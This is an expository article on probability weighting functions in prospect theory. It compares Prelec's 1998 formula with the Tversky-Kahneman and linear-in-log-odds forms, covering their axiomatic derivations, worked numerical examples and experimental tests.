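# Probability weighting functions: Prelec's 1998 formula, its rivals, and how to choose between them

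## What a probability weighting function does, and the formulas on offer

A probability weighting function describes how much a stated chance counts in a decision. The function, written w(p), turns a probability p into a weight that rises with p, from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. The weight is not a belief, so someone who knows that a lottery ticket wins one time in a million can still choose as if the chance were much higher. Such functions are used mainly in prospect theory, the account of risky choice that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, and in a family of related theories in economics. Researchers have proposed many formulas for w(p), and anyone fitting choice data or judging someone else's fit has to choose one.

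### A reversal that expected utility cannot produce

Drazen Prelec's *The Probability Weighting Function* (1998) begins with a person who prefers $100,000 for sure to a coin toss that pays $300,000 or nothing. The same person might also prefer one chance in a million at $300,000 to two chances in a million at $100,000. Few people would find this odd, since certainty is very different from a coin toss, while one and two chances in a million feel much alike. Yet the smaller prize is twice as likely as the larger one in both pairs, so the preference reverses when both chances shrink by the same factor. Economists call this pattern the common-ratio effect, and Maurice Allais described it in 1953.

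Expected utility theory, the standard economic model of choice under risk, cannot explain both preferences. It values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. If the utility of winning nothing is zero, the first preference requires u($100,000) > 0.5 × u($300,000). The second requires 0.000001 × u($300,000) > 0.000002 × u($100,000), and dividing both sides by 0.000002 gives the opposite, 0.5 × u($300,000) > u($100,000). Changing the utility function does not help, because only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, and it is the same in both choices.

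Prospect theory puts w(p) where expected utility has p. A simple prospect (x, p), which pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing, has the value

w(p) v(x),

where v is the value function that turns money into subjective value. The two preferences now require only that

w(0.5) / w(1) < v($100,000) / v($300,000) < w(0.000001) / w(0.000002).

Both inequalities can hold if halving a chance reduces its weight by a smaller proportion when the chance is already tiny. Kahneman and Tversky named this property of w subproportionality.

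Prelec's formula, with its parameter at 0.65, gives a weight of about 0.455 to one chance in two, 0.0040 to one in a million and 0.0048 to two in a million. Take a person whose value function is the square root of the amount. The sure $100,000 is worth 316 and the coin toss 0.455 × 548, or about 249, so the person takes the sure money. At the tiny odds, the larger prize is worth about 2.2 and the smaller about 1.5, so the person chooses the larger prize. The reversal also depends on the value function. With v(x) = x^0.88, which is much closer to a straight line, the same weights would lead the person to choose the coin toss over the sure money, and there would be no reversal.

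Gambles with two positive prizes need a second rule. If a gamble pays X with probability p and a smaller amount Y otherwise, its value is

w(p) v(X) + [1 − w(p)] v(Y).

The reasoning is easier to follow if we rearrange the terms as v(Y) + w(p)[v(X) − v(Y)]. The person is certain to get at least Y and has a chance p of getting the extra value from X, and the weight applies to that chance. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) extended this rule to any number of outcomes as part of cumulative prospect theory, a revised version of their theory.

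Suppose a gamble pays $100 or $50 with equal probability. Under Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, a probability of one half has a weight of about 0.421 and the value function is x^0.88, so $100 has a value of 57.5 and $50 has a value of 31.3. The gamble's value is 0.421 × 57.5 + 0.579 × 31.3, or about 42.3. Its certainty equivalent, the sure amount with the same value, is about $70.50. The gamble's average payoff is $75, and the median certainty equivalent among Tversky and Kahneman's subjects was $71.

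### The shape to match

By 1998 the published estimates of w(p) had enough in common for Prelec to list four properties that a good formula should have.

The curve crosses the diagonal from above, so people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. It crosses at about one third; the estimates Prelec collected put the crossing between 0.30 and 0.39. The curve is concave at low probabilities and convex at high ones, a shape that most authors call inverse-S and Prelec calls "s-shaped". A given probability has much the same weight for gains as for losses.

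These properties do not imply one another. A curve can cross the diagonal from above without being inverse-S shaped, and an inverse-S curve need not cross at one third. The properties also affect choices differently. For example, because the curve crosses the diagonal at a low probability, an even chance of winning gets a weight below one half, which makes people more cautious about gains.

Tversky and Kahneman attribute the inverse-S shape to diminishing sensitivity, meaning that a change in probability has less effect the further it is from impossibility or certainty. With their estimate for gains, raising a chance from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.19 to its weight and raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.29, but raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 adds only 0.05. Their data also support weighting gains and losses similarly. All 25 subjects gave an even chance a weight below one half for both gains and losses. None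 of them fitted an older class of models, in which anyone who underweights an even chance of a gain must overweight an even chance of a loss.

Together these properties explain what Tversky and Kahneman call the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes. People tend to take risks when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and to avoid them when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely. Extra weight on small chances makes lottery tickets appealing and rare accidents frightening, while reduced weight on large chances makes probable gains less appealing and probable losses less frightening.

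The median subject valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14, and a 95% chance at only $78. For losses, a 5% chance of losing $100 was as bad as losing $8 for sure, and a 95% chance was as bad as losing $84. The whole pattern appeared in 22 of the 25 subjects. The pattern also depends on the value function v, since a strongly curved v can cancel the effect of overweighting a small probability.

### From log odds to a weighting function

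Uday Karmarkar proposed the earliest of the formulas in 1978. It uses odds, p/(1−p), instead of probabilities. According to Stott's *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie*, Karmarkar assumed that the logarithm of the weight's odds is proportional to the logarithm of the probability's odds, so plotting one against the other gives a straight line through the origin. The origin represents even odds, so w(0.5) = 0.5 whatever the line's slope. When the slope is below 1, the weighting curve therefore crosses the diagonal at one half, which is too high to fit the data.

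Adding an intercept frees the crossing point. The line becomes

ln[w/(1−w)] = γ ln[p/(1−p)] + ln δ.

Taking exponentials of both sides gives w/(1−w) = δ[p/(1−p)]^γ, and solving for w gives the linear-in-log-odds form,

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1−p)^γ).

Here γ mainly governs how curved the function is and δ how high it lies. At p = 0.5 the weight is δ/(1+δ) for any γ. When γ is below 1, the curve crosses the diagonal where the odds p/(1−p) equal δ^(1/(1−γ)), so a δ below 1 puts the crossing below p = 0.5.

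Many authors call this the Goldstein-Einhorn form, after a 1987 paper by William Goldstein and Hillel Einhorn, although Stott notes that they conceived the function "not as a probability transformation". They were studying preference reversals. In the classic demonstration, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971, one gamble offers a 97% chance to win $4 and otherwise loses $1, and another offers a 31% chance to win $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. People tend to choose the safer gamble but ask a higher price to sell the riskier one. Goldstein and Einhorn found similar reversals between selling prices and ratings of attractiveness.

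Their explanation, expression theory, is that the trouble arises when people turn their judgment of a gamble into a reported answer. In *A Change-of-Process Theory for Contextual Effects and Preference Reversals*, Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) describe a person who judges how far a gamble's worth lies from its worst outcome to its best, as a proportion, and then finds the same proportion on the scale the experimenter supplies. A rating scale runs from the lowest permitted score to the highest, and a price scale runs from the gamble's worst payoff to its best.

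Suppose the proportion is 0.9 for the safe gamble and 0.4 for the risky one. On a rating scale from 0 to 80, they score 72 and 32. In dollars, if the person interpolates evenly, they are worth $3.50 and $5.50, so the risky gamble now ranks higher. The log-odds function most likely described that proportion, which like a weight lies between 0 and 1, though neither Stott nor Mellers and colleagues say so explicitly.

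Mellers and colleagues found their data inconsistent with expression theory, as did Mellers, Chang and colleagues (1992) in *Preferences, Prices, and Ratings in Risky Decision Making*. The latter also found that reversals persisted when subjects could gain money by ranking the gambles consistently. These results don't count against the formula as a weighting function, because expression theory uses the same curve for a different purpose.

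In 1992 Lattimore, Baker and Witte published a more general version, which replaces (1−p)^γ in the denominator with the sum of the other outcomes' probabilities, each raised to the power γ. With two outcomes this is the linear-in-log-odds form, but with more than two the weight depends on how the remaining probability is divided as well as on p. For example, at γ = 0.44 and δ = 0.77, a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.435 if a single outcome takes up the other half, but only 0.34 if two equally likely outcomes share it.

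### Tversky and Kahneman's formula

The formula that Tversky and Kahneman introduced in the same year is

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1−p)^c)^(1/c).

Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 function resembles the log-odds form, but the exponent 1/c on the denominator lets the curve cross the diagonal below one half without a second parameter. They chose it because it has a single parameter, can be concave in one region and convex in another, does not force w(0.5) to equal 0.5, and approximated their data reasonably well for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. They did not derive it from any principle about preferences, and Stott found no one who had since justified it that way.

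Tversky and Kahneman estimated c from the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each attended three one-hour sessions for a flat fee of $25. A computer showed a gamble and seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. The student then did the same with seven more amounts over a narrower range. The certainty equivalent was the midpoint between the lowest amount the student accepted and the highest the student rejected. Tversky and Kahneman fitted their weighting formula and a power value function to each student's answers by nonlinear regression. The median c was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, and the median value exponent was 0.88 for both.

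These are probably the best-known numbers in the field, but they come from a small, noisy set of data. When the students evaluated the same gamble again in another session, the correlation between the two sets of answers averaged only 0.55. Tversky and Kahneman trusted the qualitative pattern more than the estimates, because this kind of fit can only test the theory and the chosen formula together.

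The formula also has a mathematical defect. A weighting function should increase everywhere, but numerical calculations by Rieger and Wang (2006), in *Cumulative prospect theory and the St. Petersburg paradox*, show this one falling over part of its range when c is 0.278 or less. They believed they were the first to point out the defect, fourteen years after the formula appeared.

Differentiating the formula shows where the trouble comes from. The curve rises at p exactly when

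(1−p)^(c−1) [c + (1−c)p] > (1−c)p^c.

For p strictly between 0 and 1, the left side is greater than c and the right side is less than 1−c, so the inequality holds for any c of at least 0.5. Smaller values of c need a numerical check. As c decreases, the inequality first fails at about 0.279, for probabilities close to 0.1.

Well below the threshold, the formula gives absurd results. At c = 0.2, it gives a 1% chance a weight of 0.075 and a 50% chance a weight of 0.054, which implies that a person would prefer the 1% chance of the same prize. Ingersoll (2008), in *Non-Monotonicity of the Tversky-Kahneman Probability-Weighting Function*, shows that cumulative prospect theory could then violate first-order stochastic dominance. That is, it could favor one gamble over another that is at least as likely to reach every payoff level and more likely to reach some.

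Rieger and Wang do not consider the problem severe, since most studies had measured values of 0.3 or more. That is fair for typical estimates, but 0.3 is close to the limit, and a fitting routine that searches freely for one person's c can go below 0.279. A lower bound on c is easy to set and prevents this. Vaidanis, Stavrou and Kountouris (2026) still attach the condition that c must keep the formula strictly increasing in *Reference-Dependent Utility Optimization for Goal-Oriented Communication Systems*, an engineering paper on sharing out network resources.

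### Prelec's formula, and the three side by side

Prelec derived his formula from axioms about preferences. The one-parameter form is

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α), with α between 0 and 1.

The one-parameter formula, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α), raises −ln p to the power α, then takes the exponential of the negative of the result. The curve increases for every permitted α. For every α, it crosses the diagonal at p = 1/e, or about 0.37, because −ln p equals 1 there and 1 raised to any power is 1. As α approaches 1, the curve straightens into w(p) = p. The two-parameter form, w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α), lets the crossing point move, and a larger β lowers the whole curve.

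The table gives the weights that typical parameter values produce.

| Formula | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | Crosses diagonal at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky-Kahneman, c = 0.61 | 0.055 | 0.186 | 0.421 | 0.712 | 0.34 |
| One-parameter Prelec, α = 0.65 | 0.067 | 0.179 | 0.455 | 0.793 | 0.37 |
| Linear in log odds, γ = 0.44, δ = 0.77 | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.435 | 0.669 | 0.39 |

The table illustrates the shapes of the functions but doesn't rank them, because the parameters come from different sources. The value of c is Tversky and Kahneman's median for gains. Prelec used α = 0.65 to draw his curve alongside other people's estimates. The log-odds pair comes from an experiment that Richard Gonzalez and George Wu published in 1999. Some of the gap between the rows therefore reflects different subjects and gambles.

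At a probability of one half, the three weights lie within 0.04 of each other, so a study that used only even chances could hardly tell the formulas apart. The differences grow towards 0 and 1. A 90% chance has a weight of 0.79 in one row and 0.67 in another, and the weights of a 1% chance range from 0.055 to 0.093.

The gap becomes very large at very small probabilities. At one chance in a million, with the same parameters, the Tversky-Kahneman weight is about 0.0002, the log-odds weight 0.0018 and the Prelec weight 0.0040, about eighteen times the Tversky-Kahneman weight. All three formulas still produce the reversal in Prelec's opening example for a person with a square-root value function, but they predict very different prices that such a person would pay for the ticket. One in a million is also far outside the range of 0.05 to 0.95 for which Tversky and Kahneman vouched for their formula.

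## What each formula assumes about preferences

Prelec's formula and the linear-in-log-odds form follow from different assumptions about how people choose between gambles. An experimenter can test either assumption without first choosing a value function. The two assumptions also lead to different predictions about gambles that people could face in real life.

### Compound invariance

Prelec illustrates his assumption with a pair of judgments. A person finds $10,000 for sure exactly as good as a one-in-two chance of $30,000. The same person finds a one-in-two chance of $10,000 exactly as good as a one-in-six chance of $30,000. These indifferences show the common-ratio effect, since under expected utility the last chance would have to be one in four.

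In terms of weights, the judgments mean that

v($10,000) = w(1/2) v($30,000) and w(1/2) v($10,000) = w(1/6) v($30,000).

Dividing one equation by the other removes the value function and leaves w(1/2)² = w(1/6).

Now suppose that winning takes two successes in a row, so that 1/2 becomes 1/4 and 1/6 becomes 1/36. Prelec assumes that the same pattern holds once the smaller prize is adjusted to some new amount, $x. If $x for sure is as good as a 1/4 chance of $30,000, then a 1/4 chance of $x is as good as a 1/36 chance of $30,000. This requires w(1/4)² = w(1/36).

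Compound invariance is the general version. With ~ for indifference, it holds if, for all nonzero prizes, all probabilities and every whole number N,

(x, p) ~ (y, q) and (x, r) ~ (y, s)

together guarantee that

(x′, p^N) ~ (y′, q^N) implies (x′, r^N) ~ (y′, s^N).

With Prelec's formula, the example's equation w(1/2)² = w(1/6) becomes 2(ln 2)^α = (ln 6)^α, so α = ln 2 / ln(ln 6 / ln 2), or about 0.73. If the value function is a power function, x is then about $4,850.

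The parameter β cancels out of this calculation, as it would for any choices between simple prospects. Raising w and v to the same power changes none of those choices, and in Prelec's formula, raising w to a power changes only β. Such choices can therefore reveal α but not β.

### Why only one family of curves fits

The proof first removes the prizes. Some pair of prizes satisfies the first two indifferences exactly when w(p)w(s) = w(q)w(r), so the axiom means that this equation stays true when every probability in it is raised to the power N. Because w is strictly increasing, an inequality between the two products also keeps its direction. The equation therefore holds for the Nth powers only if it holds for the original probabilities, so it also stays true when Nth roots are taken. Combining powers and roots covers every positive rational exponent, and the continuity of w extends the result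 to every positive exponent λ.

The next step replaces p with t = −ln p, so that raising p to the power λ simply multiplies t by λ. Let h(t) = ln w(e^(−t)), the logarithm of the weight. In the special case where r = q, the equation becomes w(p)w(s) = w(q)², or

h(t₁) + h(t₂) = 2h(t₃),

and the axiom requires it to remain true when all three values of t are multiplied by λ. In other words, if h(t₃) is halfway between h(t₁) and h(t₂), it stays halfway after any rescaling.

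Prelec uses a theorem from János Aczél, which allows only functions of the form h(t) = At^C + B or h(t) = A ln t + B to have this property. The same mathematics appears in expected utility theory, where a person whose certainty equivalents for even-chance gambles always grow in proportion to the stakes must have a power or logarithmic utility function.

Here the logarithm fails. It gives w(p) = e^B(−ln p)^A, which either falls as p rises or grows without limit as p approaches 1. The power solution avoids both problems only if A is negative and C is positive. Writing A as −β and C as α, and using w(1) = 1 to set B to zero, gives

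w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α).

If the axiom applies only to probabilities below 1, B can be negative. A negative B reduces the weight of every uncertain prospect by the same fraction, so the curve jumps at certainty.

### What fixes the two parameters

Compound invariance alone allows any positive α and β. At α = 1 the formula is the power function p^β. When α is above 1, the curve crosses the diagonal from below, although studies usually find that it crosses from above.

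Subproportionality rules out both cases. It requires that, for p > q and any factor λ between 0 and 1, w(λq)/w(λp) exceeds w(q)/w(p). A curve with this property is convex when plotted on logarithmic scales. Prelec's formula gives ln w(p) = −β(−ln p)^α, which is convex in ln p only when α is below 1. Prelec notes that neither rival formula is subproportional at small probabilities. With the parameters compared earlier, the property fails below about p = 0.17 for the Tversky-Kahneman form and below about 0.10 for the log-odds form. Under the log-odds form, halving a 10% chance multiplies its weight by 0.769 and halving a 2% chance multiplies it by 0.758, whereas subproportionality requires the multiplier to be larger at the lower probability.

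To fix β, Prelec adds diagonal concavity. The curve must be concave wherever it lies above the diagonal and convex wherever it lies below, so it has to change curvature exactly where it crosses. With t = −ln p, the crossing requires βt^(α−1) = 1, and the change of curvature requires

1 − αβt^(α−1) − (1−α)/t = 0.

Substituting the first condition into the second gives t = 1. Hence β = 1, and the curve crosses at p = 1/e.

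The preferences behind diagonal concavity are harder to judge. Prelec imagines someone with ten tickets in a $100,000 sweepstakes who can trade each ticket for a 10% chance of $50. This person won't trade one ticket, will trade two for a 20% chance of $50, but won't trade all ten for $50. Diagonal concavity rules out this pattern, which Prelec calls only "faintly implausible", so the one-parameter form rests on a much less intuitive assumption than the two-parameter form. This step is also the only part of the derivation that needs the rule for gambles with two positive prizes.

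The crossing point itself has better support. The estimates Prelec collected range from 0.30 to 0.39, which puts them on both sides of 1/e. In 1994, Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho fitted nine earlier data sets and found an average crossing point of 0.35, with a standard error of 0.04.

All of these figures except the 0.30 come from the Tversky-Kahneman form, in which c alone determines where the curve crosses the diagonal. The crossing is at about 0.28 when c is 0.5 and approaches 0.5 as c approaches 1. A crossing near 1/e may therefore partly reflect the formula used to find it.

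A 1996 experiment by Wu and Gonzalez avoids this problem. They built five "ladders" of choices between a safer and a riskier gamble, adding the same chance of a prize to both gambles at each rung. Whatever the value function, preference for the safer gamble should be weakest where the weighting curve is flattest, which is where its curvature changes. In the five ladders, that preference was weakest at probabilities of 0.37, 0.40, 0.32, 0.15 and 0.35. Four of these are close to 1/e, but they show where the curvature changes, not where the curve crosses the diagonal, and they describe groups of subjects rather than individuals.

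### Changing the odds instead

Prelec also considered two other ways of transforming the probabilities in a common-ratio pattern. Conditional invariance multiplies them all by the same factor, as if every gamble depended on one further event. Projection invariance repeats the reductions, so that if (x, p) ~ (y, q) and (x, rp) ~ (y, sq), then (x, r²p) ~ (y, s²q). Each condition leads to a different formula, but both also allow the power function.

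| Assumption | What happens to the probabilities | Resulting formula for w(p) |
|---|---|---|
| Compound invariance | Raised to the same power | exp(−β(−ln p)^α) |
| Conditional invariance | Multiplied by the same factor | exp(−(β/α)(1 − p^α)) |
| Projection invariance | Reduced again by the same two factors | (1 − α ln p)^(−β/α) |
| Gonzalez and Wu's condition | Odds multiplied by the same factor | δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1−p)^γ) |

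The parameters α and β have different roles in each of the first three formulas. The formula derived from conditional invariance is awkward because its weight does not approach zero as the probability does. Projection invariance is easier to test than compound invariance because it involves only two prizes and three indifferences. Given the coin and die judgments, it implies that a 1/4 chance of $10,000 is as good as a 1/18 chance of $30,000, while Prelec's own formula gives about 1/14 instead of 1/18.

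Gonzalez and Wu gave the condition for the log-odds form in 1999, twelve years after Goldstein and Einhorn's paper. In terms of weights, it means that multiplying the odds of two probabilities by the same factor doesn't change the ratio between their weights' odds. This holds only if the odds of the weight equal a constant times a power of the odds of the probability. Unlike compound invariance, the condition needs the rule for gambles with two positive prizes, because it uses 1 − w as well as w. Ng and do Nascimento (2022) gave another derivation in *An axiomatization of the Goldstein-Einhorn weighting functions*. The Tversky-Kahneman form still appears to have no derivation.

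The coin and die example shows how far the formulas diverge. In the log-odds form with δ = 1, w(1/2) = 1/2, so the judgments require w(1/6) = 1/4. That means (1/5)^γ = 1/3 and γ = ln 3 / ln 5, or about 0.68. A 1/4 chance then has a weight of 0.321. The square of that weight, 0.103, is the weight of a probability of about 1/25, but compound invariance requires that probability to be 1/36.

Changing δ doesn't remove the disagreement. At δ = 0.77, with γ refitted, the answer is about 1/27, and it is still only 1/34 when γ reaches 1. So no inverse-S curve from the log-odds family can satisfy both the original judgments and their squared version. The Tversky-Kahneman form, fitted to the same judgments with c at about 0.75, also gives about 1/25.

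### Testing the assumption

Testing compound invariance directly requires measuring four indifferences. Answers to earlier questions are used in later ones, so errors accumulate. Aydogan, Bleichrodt and Gao knew of no one who had tried this when they wrote *An experimental test of reduction invariance* (2016).

Bleichrodt, Kothiyal, Prelec and Wakker (2013) proved that compound invariance by itself implies that people value a simple prospect as w(p)v(x). Compound invariance must therefore fail if the weight of a probability changes with the size of the prize.

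R. Duncan Luce found an equivalent condition that needs only two indifferences, which he published in *Reduction invariance and Prelec's weighting functions* (2001). It concerns two-stage gambles, written ((x, p), q), in which a person has a chance q of getting to play the gamble (x, p). Reduction invariance holds if

((x, p), q) ~ (x, r) implies ((x, p^N), q^N) ~ (x, r^N).

The person in Prelec's example finds two coin tosses in a row as good as a single 1/6 chance. The two should still be equally good when each probability is squared, so two 1/4 chances in a row should be as good as a single 1/36 chance. Luce assumed that a chance p of winning x is valued at w(p)v(x), and needed the condition only for the powers N = 2 and N = 3, because repeated squaring, cubing and taking roots come arbitrarily close to any positive power. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2009) later simplified the condition again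 in *A simple derivation of Prelec's probability weighting function*.

Aydogan and colleagues tested Luce's version on 79 students in Rotterdam and analyzed the answers of 78. Each student valued 12 two-stage gambles and 6 simple ones, all for a €200 prize, by repeatedly choosing between the gamble and sure amounts. One two-stage gamble gave a 67% chance of reaching a second stage, which had an 82% chance of winning the prize. In its "squared" version these chances were 45% and 67%, and in its "cubed" version they were 30% and 55%. Each student received €5, and ten also played one of their choices for real money.

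The experimenters estimated r, the single probability that matched a two-stage gamble, from each student's valuations of the simple gambles. They didn't ask for r directly because students might have just multiplied the two probabilities. They then checked whether the squared and cubed gambles were worth as much as simple gambles with probabilities r² and r³. If the condition holds and errors are random, about as many students should value the two-stage gamble above its match as below it.

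Over all eight tests, the data modestly supported reduction invariance, with a Bayes factor of 5.34, meaning they were about five times as probable if the condition held as if it did not. Most of the individual tests were inconclusive, and one gave strong evidence against the condition. About 60% of students satisfied it in the squared tests, about 60% in the cubed tests, and 45% in both. The standard was lenient, since students failed only if they deviated in the same direction in at least three of four tests.

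The support for Prelec's formula is even weaker because 60% of students in the same experiment valued two-stage gambles roughly as if they had first multiplied the two probabilities. Anyone who does this satisfies reduction invariance, whatever the shape of their weighting function.

With α below 1, as in the inverse-S version of the formula, a two-stage gamble should be worth less than a simple gamble with the same overall chance, just as two coin tosses were worth a 1/6 chance instead of 1/4. But most students who departed from simple multiplication found two-stage gambles more attractive, which would require α above 1. Yet the students' average valuations of simple gambles showed the usual risk seeking at small chances and risk aversion at larger ones. Aydogan and colleagues suggest that people may enjoy gambling twice.

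That explanation would undermine the test, because Luce's derivation values a two-stage gamble as w(p)w(q)v(x), with nothing added for enjoyment. This formula also implies that the order of the stages doesn't matter, but there was strong evidence that students valued the combination of 45% and 67% differently in the reverse order. Aydogan and colleagues conclude that their results endorse Prelec's function, which seems too strong given these problems.

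There has been little follow-up. The university's record of *An Experimental Test of Reduction Invariance* lists four citations. In *A Testing Method of Probability Weighting Functions From an Axiomatic Perspective* (2018), Kazuhisa Takemura and Hajime Murakami proposed an axiomatic method for testing the power function and the formulas related to conditional and projection invariance, but it does not cover compound invariance.

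### How much an axiom should count

An axiom shows which choices would contradict a formula. It doesn't make the formula more likely to be right unless people's choices satisfy that axiom more closely than they satisfy the axioms behind rival formulas. Prelec treats compound invariance as a benchmark, much as economists treat constant relative risk aversion, and sees no clear argument that real preferences are more likely to depart from it in one direction than the other.

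Telling the benchmarks apart would take fairly precise data. Suppose two people both make the coin and die judgments, one following Prelec's formula with β = 1 and the other the log-odds form with δ = 1, each with the power value function those judgments require. The first would value a 1/36 chance of $30,000 at about $780, and the second at about $560. The gap is 27% of the gamble's expected value. When Aydogan and colleagues had students value the same gamble twice, the two answers differed by a median of 18% of expected value and a mean of 60%. An experiment would therefore need many repeated answers to detect the difference in one person.

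The better reasons for using Prelec's formula are mathematical properties that hold whether or not the axiom does. One is that every permitted α and β gives an increasing curve. Another concerns the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes. With a power value function x^σ, the certainty equivalent of a simple prospect, as a share of the prize, is

exp(−(β/σ)(−ln p)^α).

With a value function x^σ, a person prefers a gamble on a single gain to its expected value when w(p)^(1/σ) is greater than p. If w is Prelec's function, w(p)^(1/σ) belongs to the same family, so when α is below 1 it always crosses the diagonal from above. A more curved value function therefore narrows the range of probabilities in which people take risks for gains but can't eliminate it. With α = 0.65 and β = 1, a person with σ = 0.88 prefers the gamble when the chance of winning is below about 24%. With σ = 0.5, the chance must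 be below about one in 1,400. The Tversky-Kahneman form with c = 0.61 and σ = 0.5 predicts no risk seeking for gains at any probability.

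## Whether one parameter is enough: curvature and elevation

Weighting curves differ in curvature and in elevation, which is how high the curve lies. The linear-in-log-odds form and Prelec's two-parameter form have a separate parameter for each property. The Tversky-Kahneman form and Prelec's one-parameter form use a single parameter for both. Gonzalez and Wu argued in 1999 that curvature and elevation reflect different things about a person, and they tested experimentally whether one parameter could describe both.

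### Discriminability and attractiveness

Gonzalez and Wu call the first property discriminability. They illustrate it with one person whose curve is almost a step function and another whose curve is almost a straight line. The first person distinguishes the impossible, the possible and the certain but hardly notices differences among the probabilities in between. The second responds about equally to every change in probability. In the log-odds form with δ = 1, setting γ to 0.1 gives a curve like the first person's, and raising a probability from 10% to 90% raises its weight only from 0.45 to 0.55. Setting γ to 0.95 gives a curve like the second person's, and the same change raises the weight from 0.11 to 0.89.

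The second property is attractiveness. Suppose two people face the same 50% chance of a prize, and one gives it a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.4. The first finds the gamble more attractive, even if both are equally good at telling probabilities apart.

In the log-odds form, each of these two weights determines a value of δ. The odds of an even chance are 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1, so w(1/2) = δ/(1+δ), which does not depend on γ. A weight of 0.6 therefore requires δ = 1.5, and a weight of 0.4 requires δ = 2/3. A plot of log odds separates the two parameters exactly, because γ is the slope of a straight line and ln δ is its height at even odds.

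On the ordinary probability scale, the separation between curvature and elevation breaks down near 0 and 1. For small p, the weight is approximately δp^γ, so both parameters affect its height and its steepness. With δ = 0.77, raising γ from 0.44 to 0.8 leaves the weight of a 50% chance at 0.435 but cuts the weight of a 1% chance from 0.093 to 0.019. The parameter δ also affects sensitivity to changes in probability. With γ = 0.44, raising δ from 0.77 to 1.5 increases the weight added by the first percentage point from 0.093 to 0.166 and reduces the weight added by the last from 0.147 to 0.081. Gonzalez and Wu acknowledged that neither their preferred formula nor Prelec's could separate curvature and elevation completely.

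Prelec's two-parameter form works in a similar way but pivots at p = 1/e, where the weight is exp(−β) whatever the value of α.

### What a single parameter rules out

A one-parameter formula fixes the relationship between curvature and elevation. In the Tversky-Kahneman form, a more curved function is also lower at even odds. The weight of an even chance is 0.48 when c is 0.8, 0.42 when c is 0.61 and 0.27 when c is 0.4. No value of c raises it above one half, so the formula cannot describe someone who weights an even chance at 0.6.

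Prelec's one-parameter form allows even less variation in elevation. Its curve always crosses the diagonal at 1/e, so the weight of an even chance falls only from 0.5 to 0.37 as α falls from 1 towards 0. The formula can describe differences between people in discriminability, but almost none in attractiveness.

These restrictions would be harmless if people's choices satisfied them. A formula with fewer parameters needs less data to estimate, and a true restriction makes the estimates more precise.

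### Ten people, one at a time

Gonzalez and Wu asked ten graduate students to value 165 gambles, made by combining 15 pairs of outcomes with 11 probabilities. The students chose between each gamble and menus of sure amounts, and Gonzalez and Wu inferred their certainty equivalents from these choices.

A certainty equivalent depends on both the value function and the weighting function, so a wrong assumption about one can distort the estimate of the other. Gonzalez and Wu assumed no formula for either. They treated the value of each sum of money and the weight of each probability as a separate unknown, and estimated them by alternating least squares. The procedure starts with provisional weights and finds the values that minimize the squared errors in predicting a student's answers. It then holds those values fixed, finds the best weights, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.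 Each probability appeared in 15 gambles, so 15 answers contributed to each weight.

Both one-parameter forms fitted the median data well, so there was little reason to add a second parameter. Statistical tests on the individual data, however, rejected the one-parameter forms for six of the ten students, the two-parameter Prelec form for one, and the linear-in-log-odds form for none.

Subjects 6 and 9 show why medians can mislead. Their fitted curves have nearly the same γ but different values of δ.

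| Data | γ | δ | w(0.1) | w(0.5) | w(0.9) | Crosses diagonal at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject 6 | 0.89 | 1.33 | 0.158 | 0.571 | 0.904 | 0.93 |
| Subject 9 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.120 | 0.474 | 0.856 | 0.32 |
| Median of ten | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.227 | 0.435 | 0.669 | 0.39 |

Both subjects distinguished probabilities well. Subject 9's curve stays close to the diagonal and crosses it near one third, much as Prelec's formula requires. Subject 6 overweighted almost every probability up to 93%. A one-parameter form that matched their similar curvature would give them nearly the same curve. When one person's curve lies above the typical curve and another's lies below it, the median can fall close to a formula that fits neither person.

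Ten people are enough to show that some individuals do not fit a one-parameter form, but too few to show how common they are. Even if the ten had been chosen at random, six rejections would give a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 88% for the true share of people who do not fit. The difference between one rejection and none is also far too small to rank the two-parameter formulas.

The values γ = 0.44 and δ = 0.77 should not be treated as universal constants. In *All over the map*, l'Haridon and Vieider (2019) measured the risk preferences of 2,939 people in 30 countries. In their data, attitudes to risk depended on the probabilities in every country, but the parameters differed systematically between Western and non-Western countries.

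It matters most whose parameters are used when the probability is very small. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) applies Gonzalez and Wu's estimates to a probability of one in a million. One student's parameters, γ = 0.27 and δ = 1.19, give a weight of about 0.03, more than ten times the weight from the median parameters. The paper presents these figures only as a sensitivity test, on the grounds that nobody had measured weights for probabilities below 1%.

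That student is also a counterexample to the Tversky-Kahneman form. The student's curve is very flat in the middle, yet it gives an even chance a weight of 0.54. In the Tversky-Kahneman formula, a strongly curved function always gives an even chance a weight well below one half.

### Do the parameters measure what their names suggest?

If γ measures how well people distinguish chances and δ measures how much they like betting on them, familiarity might affect both. Michael Kilka and Martin Weber tested this in 2001 with investments in familiar and unfamiliar stocks. Investors do not know the probability that a stock will rise, so Kilka and Weber used a two-stage model, in which people first judge the probability of an event and then apply a weighting function to that judgment.

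Abdellaoui, l'Haridon and Zank (2009) report in *Separating Curvature and Elevation* that both parameters were higher for the familiar stock, but only the difference in γ was statistically significant. This fits the psychological reading of γ fairly well, because people should find it easier to distinguish chances in a field they know. It also suggests that the two properties may move together in practice, though the evidence for a change in elevation is weak. Even if familiarity affected both, that would not justify a one-parameter formula, because two parameters can share a cause without one determining the other.

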